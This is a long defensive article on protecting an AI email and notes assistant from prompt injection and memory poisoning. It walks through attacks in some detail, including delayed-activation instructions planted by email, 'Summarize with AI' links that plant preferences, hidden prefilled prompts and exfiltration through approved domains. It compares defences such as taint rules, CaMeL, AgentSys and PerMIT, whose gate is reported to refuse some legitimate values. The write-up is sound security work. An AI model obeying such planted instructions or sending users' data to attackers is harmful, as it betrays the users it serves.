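Suppose the owner reads one approval request in five and recognises half of the malicious ones they read. Approval then stops 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of attacks. These numbers are only illustrative. The reports on EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and SearchLeak contain no measurements of how carefully people read approval requests, so we can't tell from them whether 10% is too low.

In the accountant case, *d* may be low even for a careful reader, unless the request shows that the address came from an outside email and that the owner has never written to it.

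Asking the owner for approval less often should raise *a*. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, not for everything. If the assistant sends 20 emails a day, approving each one means 7,300 requests a year. If the software asks only about new recipients, and there is one a week, the owner gets 52 requests a year, including one for the stranger's address.

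### What existing tools can still do

Conventional security tools still help. A mail filter stops crude attacks, and endpoint software may catch the malware in an attachment like Barracuda's. Most importantly, ordinary software can limit where an assistant sends data without determining why the assistant is sending it.

Willison argues that data theft of this kind requires three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and he thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Limiting the assistant to a list of approved destinations does this, provided that none of them can pass data to an attacker.

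It is hard to ensure that no approved domain can pass data to an attacker. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, limited the domains from which its assistant's replies could load images, but the registration of one domain on the list had expired. Researchers registered it and received the data. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can set up a page and log the requests it receives. In the EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks, the approved domains belonged to Microsoft, and its own services forwarded the data. Varonis therefore advises companies to check their lists for any service that fetches web addresses on a user's behalf.

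Anthropic's tool for reading web pages lets its model Claude open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Willison wrote in September 2025 that not letting Claude make up its own addresses gave the most protection against common attacks. ZombieAgent then defeated a similar restriction in ChatGPT. Anthropic also lets developers limit the tool to named domains, which Willison considers a much stronger protection.

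He dismisses partial protection because "99% is a failing grade" in application security, where an attacker will find the remaining 1%. This argument is persuasive for a large company that an attacker has singled out, but less so for a self-employed person who is one of a thousand recipients of the same email, since the sender has little reason to keep working on the few who don't fall for it.

For email, the list of destinations can be the owner's existing correspondents. A rule that holds any message to a new address would have stopped the March invoices, and it checks only the *r* in the authorisation function. It would also hold the first email to every new client, and to the accountant if the accountant's address really changed.

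Logs also become more useful once the owner knows what to look for. After the real accountant asks about the missing invoices, the owner can search the mail log for the stranger's address and find out which documents went there.

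## Rules on what an assistant may store and send

The rule that holds any email to a new address applies regardless of what the clipped message said. Other rules of this kind limit what an assistant may read, save or send. Since these rules don't depend on recognising malicious text, an attacker gains little by wording the text more politely. But they also stop legitimate work, sometimes a great deal of it.

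### A combination to avoid

Users can easily and accidentally assemble the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a GitHub connector that had all three by itself. It could read comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish proposed changes. A mailbox also has all three, because it holds private messages, receives mail from strangers, and can send mail.

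Companies usually fix a reported leak by closing the route the data took. But a user who combines tools from several sources may open a route that none of those companies has checked, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination.

A similar rule followed in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail from anyone, searches old mail for context and sends replies. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reprints the rule itself, which allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

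- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The rule is a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Willison's trifecta concerns theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can delete the owner's notes, but can't send anything, lacks one part of the trifecta but has all three of Meta's properties. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if it works under supervision, such as with a person approving its actions.

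Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. An assistant that can read the clipped message and the owner's notes, but can't send or change anything, can still tell the owner that the accountant has a new address. The owner may then send the invoices there.

Applying the rule to one session at a time causes a bigger problem when the assistant has a memory, because its notes may include something a stranger wrote months ago. If the assistant opens no mail or web pages today, it seems to process no untrustworthy input, so the rule appears to let it search those notes and send email. To apply the rule properly, the software has to treat any note containing a stranger's text as untrustworthy input whenever the assistant retrieves it.

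### An instruction that waits for the right topic

An attacker can exploit this gap through delayed activation, which means planting an instruction that has no effect until a certain subject comes up. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, measured how well this works on a simulated email assistant. (The name combines the Trojan Horse with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that handles long-term memory.)

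The attacker sends one email containing an instruction, for example to forward any message in which the user discusses tax. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the memory system saves the instruction. Weeks later, the user asks a question about tax and mentions their income. The assistant retrieves the planted memory and emails the user's question to the attacker.

Nothing unusual happens until the user types something worth stealing, and by then they have probably forgotten the email. The software now adds the planted text to the system prompt with the other memories, rather than returning it as a tool result, so a defence that guards only tool results will miss it. Models also tend to trust the system prompt more than tool results.

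Das and colleagues tested four memory designs:

- a saved list of facts, which the assistant reads in full every time
- Mem0, in which a separate model extracts facts and the software retrieves the 10 most relevant
- searchable chunks, in which the software cuts past conversations into pieces of 512 characters and retrieves eight
- recent history, in which everything stays in the context until the oldest part no longer fits

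The attacks covered five topics: finance, health, law, tax and identity documents. For each combination of topic, memory design and defence, an automated search revised the attack email for up to 40 rounds, testing each version on a copy of the assistant. The researchers then ran the best version three times on each of four new test cases, so each reported rate covers 60 runs across the five topics. They counted an attack as successful only if the attacker received all the personal information in the user's message.

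After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the memory design. The rates were high immediately after the planting and didn't decline with time. Individual results varied a lot. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times for the recent-history design, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the shuffles and much less often in the other six.

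The attack success rate also depends on the model. On GPT-5-mini, it ranged from 15% for the saved list to 85% for Mem0. Unchanged, the attacks written for GPT-5-mini succeeded in 0% to 70% of runs on the larger GPT-5. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on seven other models in *PerMIT*, a paper on a defence of the same name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, while the rate reached 75% on Gemma-4-31B and 80% on Kimi-K2.5. An owner can't assume that their assistant is as vulnerable as Gemini was or as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

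### Four defences and the step each one interrupts

Like other memory poisoning, this attack has three steps: saving, retrieval and action (here, sending an email). Das and colleagues tested four defences that each interrupt one of these steps:

- Save only the user's words. The memory keeps what the user typed and discards the assistant's replies and all tool results.
- Save nothing after reading untrusted text. Once the assistant opens the inbox, it can't write to its memory for the rest of the session.
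- Shorten entries. The software limits each memory to 80 characters, so that a long instruction loses its end or breaks into pieces that a search may not retrieve together.
- Block sending in tainted sessions. The assistant can save and retrieve anything, but it can't send email in a session that involves untrusted text.

These are the attack success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions:

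| Defence | Saved list | Mem0 | Searchable chunks | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Save only the user's words | – | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted text | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Shorten entries | 85% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Block sending in tainted sessions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dashes mark combinations that make no sense. For instance, the assistant writes the entries in a saved list, so a planted instruction could make it write something the user never said.

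Shortening was the weakest defence because the automated search found instructions that fit into 80 characters. It did nothing to protect the saved list on Gemini. It worked better on GPT-5-mini, where it stopped all attacks except 15% of those on searchable chunks.

If the memory keeps only the user's words, the planted instruction should never enter it, so the remaining 5% to 10% is surprising. The hostile email may still have been in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again in the later session. An assistant with no memory also failed in 5% of the runs on Gemini, which fits this explanation. The rates are also imprecise, since even zero successes in 60 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

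### Why an average can hide a broken task

Das and colleagues measured usefulness on seven kinds of task. Some only test memory, such as recalling a fact the user stated long ago. Others require the assistant to read the inbox, send a reply, or both. The table gives the ordinary average of the seven success rates, followed by their harmonic mean, again for Gemini 3.1 Pro without an attack:

| Defence | Saved list | Mem0 | Searchable chunks | Recent history |
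|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 / 72 | 94 / 93 | 99 / 99 | 86 / 0 |
| Save only the user's words | – | 76 / 50 | 89 / 70 | 75 / 0 |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted text | 54 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 57 / 0 |
| Shorten entries | 59 / 48 | 79 / 64 | 89 / 88 | – |
| Block sending in tainted sessions | 51 / 0 | 65 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 57 / 0 |

The harmonic mean of *n* success rates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

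*H* = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

A very small rate has a very large reciprocal, which pulls the harmonic mean down. If an assistant completes six kinds of task every time and a seventh 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 87% and the harmonic mean is 44%. If it never completes the seventh, the ordinary average is still 86%, but the harmonic mean is zero.

With searchable chunks, blocking sending gives an average of 71. We would expect the same average if five kinds of task worked perfectly and two kinds of email reply never worked (5/7 ≈ 71%). The assistant would then be almost useless to someone who uses it mainly to answer mail.

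The harmonic mean can't fall below zero, so it can't show any further damage a defence does to the recent-history design. That design already scores zero without a defence, presumably because it loses facts that are too old to fit in the context.

The defences break different tasks. When the memory keeps only the user's words, the assistant mostly forgets its own earlier suggestions. With searchable chunks, its success at recalling them fell from 95% to 25%. When the memory saves nothing after the assistant reads untrusted text, the assistant can't later recall anything from a session in which it opened the inbox. Shortening causes smaller losses across many tasks.

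Das and colleagues therefore suggest weighting the tasks by how often the user needs them. Searchable chunks gave the best results for all three patterns of use they examined. The best defence for people who mostly want the assistant to remember things was to save nothing after it had read untrusted text, while the best for people who mostly want help with email was to save only the user's words.

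None of the three defences that act on the memory would reliably have stopped the accountant message. The user clipped it, so software that counts clippings as the user's own words would have kept it. The assistant didn't write the note, so limits on what the assistant may save wouldn't have applied. A note that gives the accountant's new address needs only about 60 characters, so shortening would have left it intact.

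### The taint rule applied to the invoices

Taint is a mark on data from an untrusted source that passes to everything derived from it. The version that Das and colleagues used to block sending marks whole sessions:

1. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
3. Anything the assistant saves gets the label that the session has at that moment.
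4. The software refuses every attempt to send email from a tainted session.

In the accountant case, suppose the software also marks everything the owner clips as tainted. When the owner types "Send the March invoices to my accountant," the search returns the clipped message and the session becomes tainted. The software then refuses to send the invoices, so the stranger gets nothing, even though no model has judged whether the message was honest.

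Suppose a client, Anna, asks for a meeting and the owner types, "Reply to Anna's email and say Tuesday at ten is fine." The assistant opens the inbox to find her email, which taints the session, so the software blocks the reply, even though the owner supplied the whole answer and nothing in Anna's email needed to affect it. The rule also blocks invoices to the accountant's real address if the assistant first learned that address from an email.

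Searching the notes can have the same effect as opening the inbox. If a fifth of the notes came from outside and a search returned eight at random, at least one would be tainted 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The owner would therefore have to send the email by hand in most sessions that involved a search.

The rule is inconvenient, but it provably stops a planted memory from making the assistant send an email. If one did, the session must have been untainted, by rule 4. But the assistant saved the planted memory after reading the inbox, so rules 1 to 3 labeled it tainted, and retrieving it tainted the session, which is a contradiction.

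The proof assumes that taint always propagates correctly. It doesn't cover laundering, in which untrusted text ends up in a memory with a clean label, or data that leaves through the arguments of a tool not listed as a sending tool. A web search, for example, reveals its query to whoever runs the search service.

The program that enforces the rule can also contain mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues ran the benchmark's own version of the rule on the model GLM-5, 10% of the attacks succeeded with two of the memory designs. In all four successful attacks, the tool for searching the inbox marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but didn't update the part that decides whether to send. This fault may also explain why the rule seems to have allowed replies that combine new mail with older facts in the original tests, when it should have blocked them.

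### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

A developer can prevent the model that chooses actions from reading untrusted text, instead of blocking all sending. In 2023, Willison proposed using one model to plan the work and call the tools, and a second model, with no tools, to read untrusted text. The first model uses a label to refer to the second model's output, without seeing the output itself.

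CaMeL, a system from 2025, builds on this idea. For the invoices, the planner would receive only the owner's sentence and produce a plan to find the accountant's address, find the March invoices, and email them to that address. The reader would extract the address from the notes. A command hidden in a note couldn't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads the note.

Separation alone wouldn't protect the invoices, though, because the plan is what the owner wanted and only the address is wrong. CaMeL also has policies on which data may go into which tool calls, and it can ask the user to confirm. A policy that rejected recipients from untrusted notes would stop the email, much as the taint rule does, but it would allow the reply to Anna if the software already had her address from a trusted source.

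FIDES, also from 2025, is more flexible. It can hide a tool's result from the planner or give the planner only limited information about it, such as a yes or no. If the planner checks whether an email mentions an invoice, a malicious email can at most make the answer wrong. A wrong answer may still lead the planner to choose the wrong next step, but the attacker can't write that step. Jiang and colleagues note that FIDES comes with a formal model of these guarantees, while CaMeL's developers left formal verification for later.

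### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Another method uses fewer resources and removes most of the untrusted text before the assistant's model reads it. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe that tools often return far more than a task requires. To send an email, the assistant needs only an address, but a contacts program may also return a phone number, a description and comments, any of which could contain an instruction.

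When the assistant calls a tool, the software asks a language model what data to expect, what format it should have, and what limits apply to the values. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120. A model then extracts the data that fits and discards the rest.

This doesn't work when the task needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. In that case, the software first gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the text may contain an instruction, and the software either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the part that caused the call.

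Combining both methods kept the average attack success rate below 1% in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, with three open models and three standard styles of attack. Yu and colleagues' method allowed 0.2 to 1 successful attack per 100 completed tasks, compared with 3 to 6 for the best alternative they tested, which removes tools the task doesn't need.

The stranger's address would pass these checks because it is a valid email address and is what the task requires. Extracting it would also discard the rest of the message, including the claim that the address had changed, which might have made a careful model or owner suspicious.

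### AgentSys and isolated working memory

AgentSys, a defence from Wen and colleagues, also limits what a tool can return to the main model. Before each call, the main model specifies the fields it needs and their types. A temporary worker model reads the result in a separate context, fills in the fields and is then discarded, along with everything it read. Only the completed fields enter the main model's context.

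A worker can call further tools. When it tries to use one that changes or sends something, another model, the checker, compares the call with the user's request. The checker sees the request and a list of earlier calls, but none of the text that tools returned, so instructions hidden in a note can't reach it directly. If the checker rejects the call, the software removes anything in the returned text that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again.

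Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% | – |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

Isolation provides most of the protection, and the checks mainly restore the usefulness lost to isolation. The complete system used about four times as many tokens as an undefended assistant, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

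CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended assistant. A small, older model like GPT-4o-mini may be bad at planning without reading what it finds, so a stronger model might do better. But Jiang and colleagues cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed no tasks. Those tasks were dynamic, so a plan made at the start could easily become useless.

Attacks designed with knowledge of how AgentSys works succeeded somewhat more often than the standard attack. An automated search that repeatedly refined the hostile text reached a success rate of 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. AgentSys is weakest where a field can hold any text, such as a name, because an attacker can put an instruction there.

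For the accountant message, a more serious limitation is that the checker examines only calls that a worker proposes. A worker would return the stranger's address in the correct field, and the main model would then propose emailing the invoices to that address, without any part of AgentSys checking the recipient.

### PerMIT and the confirmation gate

PerMIT, published in October 2026, applies the separation of planning and reading to an assistant's long-term memory. Only what the user types and what someone has explicitly confirmed counts as trusted. Pasted text does not, so the clipped message would presumably be labeled untrusted from the start, even though the owner saved it.

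The invoices would go through PerMIT like this:

1. The owner types the request, which the protected model can read.
2. The protected model asks for the accountant's address. A separate reader model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted notes.
3. The protected model receives only a handle, which stands for the address without revealing it.
4. The protected model proposes an email to the handle. The software pauses at a confirmation gate and displays the exact address, where it came from and what the owner asked for.
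5. A person or a language model accepts or rejects the address. If the answer is yes, the software sends the email to exactly that address.

Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees for this design, and a computer program for checking proofs, Lean 4, has verified the core of both. One guarantee is that every value in a sensitive tool call is something the user typed or someone confirmed for that tool. The other concerns the protected model's behaviour. Take two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted notes. If *D* is everything the software displayed for confirmation, together with the decisions, and *B* is everything the protected model did, then

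*D*(*r*₁) = *D*(*r*₂) implies *B*(*r*₁) = *B*(*r*₂)

Hidden notes can therefore influence the protected model only through what the gate displays, but the displayed address may still be wrong. The proofs treat any confirmed value as trusted, so the safety of the invoices depends entirely on the decision in step 5.

The next table compares PerMIT's results on the Trojan Hippo benchmark with those of an undefended assistant that uses searchable chunks. In the PerMIT columns, the assistant's own model makes the gate decisions. Each usefulness entry again gives the ordinary average, then the harmonic mean.

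| Model | Attack success, undefended | Usefulness, undefended | Attack success, PerMIT | Usefulness, PerMIT | Harmless values refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 86 / 82 | 0% | 93 / 90 | 13% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 73 / 67 | 0% | 88 / 87 | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% | 68 / 54 | 0% | 91 / 89 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 99 / 99 | 0% | 83 / 79 | 14% |

PerMIT let the assistant reply to email, which the taint rule had blocked. With three of the models, the assistant was more useful under PerMIT than with no defense, though part of that gain may come from PerMIT's better method of searching the notes. GPT-5.4 became noticeably less useful.

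The zeros are weaker evidence for the gate than they seem. Claude had resisted every attack without PerMIT. In a control test where the gate accepted everything, no more than 10% of attacks got through on any of the four models, often because the reader had already returned a harmless value or refused. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the gate against attackers who keep revising their text to get past it.

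The gate sometimes refuses legitimate values. It refused 9% to 14% of them when the assistant's own model made the decisions, and 8% to 32% with two much smaller models. With Kimi-K2.5 and one of the small models, the harmonic mean fell to 50, compared with 90 when every decision was correct. An owner who wants to save money by using a small model at the gate would need to test it with their own assistant first.

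Leaving the decisions to the owner takes up the owner's attention. Claude's run produced 107 confirmation requests in 120 harmless tests, or nearly one per task, which would make approval fatigue likely. The best results for PerMIT assume a user who always decides correctly. An owner who wrongly believes that the accountant has moved to a new address won't do that, and neither will a language model that can't phone the accountant to check.

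PerMIT reduces the number of confirmation requests by remembering each approval. Once an owner has approved an address for email, the assistant can send to it again without asking, whatever the purpose, date or attachment. An owner who approved the stranger's address for a short thank-you note in February would get no request when the assistant sent the March invoices there. Louck's defence avoids this by making each approval valid only once, which means more requests.

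## Protecting one person's notes without a security department

CaMeL, AgentSys and PerMIT are programs that a developer has to build into an assistant. The owner of the 5,000 notes probably uses a ready-made assistant and can't change how it plans. They can still decide which folders it opens, which tools it has, and what enters the store.

### What a personal store lacks and what it has

The owner lacks three protections that a company has: an administrator who can switch off a risky feature for everyone, logs from every computer collected in one place, and a security policy that someone has usually tested before anyone relies on it.

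But the owner knows what the notes are supposed to contain. They know who their accountant is and have the accountant's phone number, information no content detector has. They also write to few people, so a rule that holds mail to new addresses might interrupt them once a week, while in a large sales department it would interrupt someone all day.

The notes may also be plain files. Obsidian, a popular notes program, keeps each note as a text file in an ordinary folder, which it calls a vault. Späti (2026), in *Keep AI Out of Your (Obsidian) Vault*, points out that this makes it very easy to connect an AI agent. Plain files also help the owner, because any program can search them, copy them or compare them with last week's versions.

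Polleo.ai, which makes an AI plugin for Obsidian, argues in *The Second Dimension* that a vault of notes needs more protection than a programmer's code. A programmer can read an agent's changes and undo the bad ones, whereas a vault may hold years of private reflection. The contrast is partly wrong, since an owner who keeps old versions can undo a bad edit to a note just as easily. But faulty code often fails visibly, while a false address in a note has no effect until someone uses it, and if they send an invoice to it, undoing the edit won't get the invoice back.

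### How outside text gets in

- **Web clippings.** The owner saves an article, or asks the assistant to save it. As *The Second Dimension* notes, the file system then can't distinguish the article from a note the owner wrote.
- **Mail.** The owner clips messages, or the assistant reads the inbox. For Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist set up an AI agent on a small computer, with a throwaway mail account and fake files. The agent summarised unread mail every five minutes, and the journalist used an email to compromise the computer. This was one setup with one locally run model, so it doesn't show how often such an attack works.
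- **Shared folders.** Anyone who can edit a shared folder can add a note to it. Settings files can arrive the same way. The developer of an AI plugin for Obsidian warns in Vault Intelligence's *Security and Robustness in Obsidian AI Plugins* that someone who alters a synced settings file could make a plugin start a different program.
- **Plugins.** These are small programs by outside developers that add features to the notes program. They can write notes as well as read them.
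- **Links that prefill a prompt.** Most large assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt. A click opens the assistant with that prompt already entered, as if the user had typed it.

The last route differs because the text arrives in the user's turn, where the assistant is supposed to follow instructions.

### Companies that plant preferences in assistants' memories

In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of businesses that use such links for promotion. Its researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

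The companies mostly put the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A visitor who clicks the button gets a summary of the page, but the link's prompt also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to prefer it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts added passages of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. A free software package supplies the code for the buttons, so the technique takes almost no skill to use.

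The study counts attempts and does not measure how many succeeded. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The study does not give the total number of links examined, so the owner cannot use it to estimate what share of the links in their inbox carry such prompts. The prompts all contained commands such as "remember", and the search queries that Microsoft published for security teams look for such words, so they have the same weakness as other phrase rules.

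The Decoder's *Some Summarize with AI buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a screenshot from Microsoft's demonstration of a planted memory. The entry, under the heading "Interests", records that the assistant treated an invented website, ProductivityHub.com, as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. This turned the website's request into the user's apparent preference in one step, hiding where it came from.

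Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, and to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as program downloads. It also recommends reading the assistant's saved memories, deleting any that the user doesn't remember creating, and clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. It further suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, but this seems weaker, because an assistant that treats a company as a trusted source may cite that company's own website.

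Reading the prompt before sending it doesn't always help either. In March 2026, TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reported that researchers at the company Oasis could hide part of a prefilled prompt with formatting codes. The user saw an ordinary prompt, but Claude also processed the hidden part when the user pressed Enter. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

### Eight measures, in order

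The table ranks the eight measures roughly by how much protection they give for the effort. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has compared all eight on the same store. The first two are at the top because several of the others depend on them. The fifth gives the strongest protection on its own but takes the most time.

| Measure | Attack step it blocks | Minutes a week (illustrative) | Support |
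|---|---|---|---|
| A separate folder for imported text | Retrieval, if the search leaves the folder out | 2 | Reasoned |
| An origin line in each note, set on import | Action, if the software or owner checks it | 2 | Experiments with similar labels |
| Read-only access by default | Saving by the assistant | 2 | Reasoned, with experiments on memory |
| Edits only as proposed changes, with old versions kept | Saving by the assistant | 5 | Reasoned |
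| No session that both reads imported text and sends | Sending | 10 | Experiments |
| Remote images and automatic links off | Sending through a web request | 1 | Demonstrated attacks |
| Few plugins | Entry | 2 | Reasoned from individual cases |
| Regular reading of saved memories | Later retrieval | 5 | Reasoned |

The total is 29 minutes a week. The times are invented for illustration, based on a week with 14 imported notes, 20 edits that the assistant proposes, and 10 emails that need something from imported text. Someone who rarely lets the assistant send anything would spend much less.

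### Keeping imported text apart

The owner creates a folder called "Imported" and sets the clipping tool to save there. The owner also puts anything pasted from elsewhere in this folder, along with the assistant's summaries, except those based only on notes the owner wrote. The folder provides no protection until the owner excludes it from the assistant's search. The protection also fails if the owner later moves the accountant message to a folder called "Accountant".

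Späti proposes keeping all AI-written text out of the vault, because after a while he can't tell whether he or an AI wrote a passage. He wants good notes that are easy to search and isn't writing about security. But an owner who follows his advice will also have fewer AI-written summaries to trace after an attack.

Polleo.ai's plugin, Gryphon, adds a check at import. Many agents have one setting for how often they ask permission, so a user who tires of the questions reduces them for every operation. Gryphon keeps a separate list of operations that always need approval, including deleting whole folders and saving a web page to the vault. Separating the two settings is sensible, but *The Second Dimension* goes too far in claiming that this approval stops indirect prompt injection, because the owner clipped the accountant message on purpose and would have approved it.

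An origin line records how the text arrived, for example "email, sender not in contacts, 12 February". The importing program should write it, since an owner in a hurry will forget. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a separate authority label reduced unauthorised actions far more than a written description of the source.

Those labels reached the model with each claim, but a line at the top of a file may not reach it with the text below. With default settings, OpenAI's file search splits a 3,000-token note into about seven overlapping pieces, and only the first contains the top line. Storing the note's origin as a file attribute in the search system avoids the problem.

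An attacker can also write a false origin line inside the message, so the software should accept that line only from the importing program. Vault Intelligence similarly removes the block of fields at the top of any note a model writes and lets only ordinary code change those fields. The stated purpose is to protect Obsidian's index, but it would also keep a model from labelling its own text as the owner's.

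### Limiting what the assistant can change

Obsidian now offers official connectors, which teach AI agents to search, write and manage notes. Obsidian's *Connectors* describes no read-only option. Xataka's *Obsidian no quería meter una IA nativa en su app de notas* explains that the agent needs no login, only read and write access to the vault's folder. It adds that Notion, a rival program, has its own agents and an official server that lets outside assistants read and write pages.

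A read-only limit for an Obsidian vault therefore has to come from the agent, a plugin or the operating system. The plugin Chatobby offers read-only, workspace and full-access modes, but its maker warns that these are application permissions, not an operating-system sandbox. The plugin's own code enforces the limit, so a bug in that code could remove it. It is safer to give the assistant a copy of the notes, or to run it under a separate user account without permission to change them.

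Read-only access stops the assistant from writing the stranger's address into a summary or over the real address. An owner who mostly asks questions loses little by it. But the assistant can still read the false address and send mail to it, and its memory may be on the provider's servers, where the restriction doesn't apply. Read-only access doesn't keep the notes private either. Obsidian says that the AI model processes every note an agent reads, and advises users to review the agent's privacy policy first.

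When the assistant needs to edit notes, the owner can have it propose changes rather than make them directly. A version-control program such as Git keeps earlier versions of the files, so the owner can compare the assistant's version with the previous one, accept or reject it, and restore an earlier version later. The maker of the Vault Operator plugin advertises a simpler method, in which every write needs approval and one click undoes a change.

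Vault Intelligence displays proposed changes as raw text in its confirmation window, so that formatting codes can't hide part of them. An owner who compares versions in Git gets the same benefit.

This kind of review is good at catching deletions and strange additions but bad at catching plausible false sentences, and 20 proposals a week are enough to cause approval fatigue. Individual developers designed these plugins, and Vault Intelligence gives no figures on how often users catch a harmful edit.

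### Limiting what can leave

The fifth measure follows from what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, an automatic rule against sending from tainted sessions stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro but also blocked ordinary replies.

A single owner can apply the rule less strictly by using the assistant in two configurations. One can read everything, including the imported folder and the inbox, but can't send. The other can send but can open only the owner's own notes and contacts. If the mail connector combines reading and sending, the owner can leave it disconnected and copy the assistant's draft into the mail program by hand. This copying takes most of the ten minutes.

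The owner can defeat the rule by carrying text from one configuration to the other, for example by retyping the stranger's address.

Turning off remote images and automatic links blocks leaks like those in EchoLeak and the other attacks that used an image request. The owner then occasionally has to click to load a picture. Mail programs commonly have a setting for images. An assistant's chat window may not, and then the owner depends on the provider's protections.

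Some plugins restrict web requests, but the owner needs to know what the restriction protects against. Vault Intelligence blocks requests to the owner's computer and home network, because an instruction in a downloaded note could send the assistant to a private service there. It still allows requests to ordinary public websites, which would include an attacker's.

Data can also leave through the provider's own services. In the Oasis attack, the environment where Claude ran code couldn't connect to outside servers, but it could connect to Anthropic's. The attacker wrote a prompt that included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account and instructions to upload a file of the victim's private information there, which no image setting would have prevented. TechRadar reported that Anthropic was still working on the remaining flaws that the attack used.

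### Plugins and saved memories

Obsidian starts in Restricted mode, which stops plugins by outside developers from running. Obsidian's *Plugin security* explains that this is because the program can't reliably limit a plugin to particular permissions. Any plugin can read files elsewhere on the computer, connect to the internet and install other programs.

*The future of Obsidian plugins* (kepano, 2026) reports that outside developers have made more than 4,000 plugins and themes. Obsidian automatically scans every plugin version for malware and security flaws and publishes the results as a scorecard. People also review popular, featured and flagged plugins. A plugin that saves web pages as advertised would probably pass the scan, even though it may import a false note.

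The AI plugins with approval windows and read-only modes are also third-party plugins, so the owner has to turn off Restricted mode to use them. The owner can keep sensitive notes in a second vault without plugins, because Restricted mode is set separately for each vault, and remove unused plugins from the first vault once a month.

Browser extensions need the same care. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* describes a Claude extension that trusted every address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses had a flaw that let attackers run their own code. A victim only had to visit a malicious page. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.41, but the fix protected only people who had the update.

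The last measure is to read the assistant's saved memories. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists them under Settings → Chat → Copilot chat → Manage settings → Personalization → Saved memories. Microsoft says users can delete individual entries there or turn the feature off, and that most assistants have a similar page.

An owner who looks only for commands will miss most planted entries. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a proposed memory defence, includes instructions for a model that judges whether an attack has reached memory. They explain that memory poisoning usually works by planting a fact or preference, and they count these kinds of entry as planted:

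- a fact that makes the attacker's goal the natural next step, such as an address for confidential archives
- a preference that someone has attributed to the user or the user's team
- a detail that makes the attacker's company or source seem trustworthy
- a cautious version of any of these, such as "may consider" a product

Any of these could also be genuine, so it helps to ask whether the owner remembers saying it. But the owner might well remember agreeing to something in a case like the one Dash and colleagues describe, where a document tells the assistant to save a security exemption if the owner answers "yes". The assistant summarises the document and asks the owner a question, and the owner's "yes" triggers the save.

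In assistants that accept standing instructions, the owner could add a rule about saving memories. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote one for their tests. It allows the model to save a memory only when the user explicitly asks for it in their own typed words, and tells the model to ignore requests inside documents, even those phrased as if the user had written them. A bare "yes" wouldn't satisfy this rule. The model may still not follow the rule, since it is only an instruction.

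Nobody seems to have measured how many planted memories people notice when they read their assistant's list of saved memories. If they read it only once a month, a planted memory can also influence the assistant for up to a month before they have a chance to notice it.

### The rules applied to the 5,000 notes

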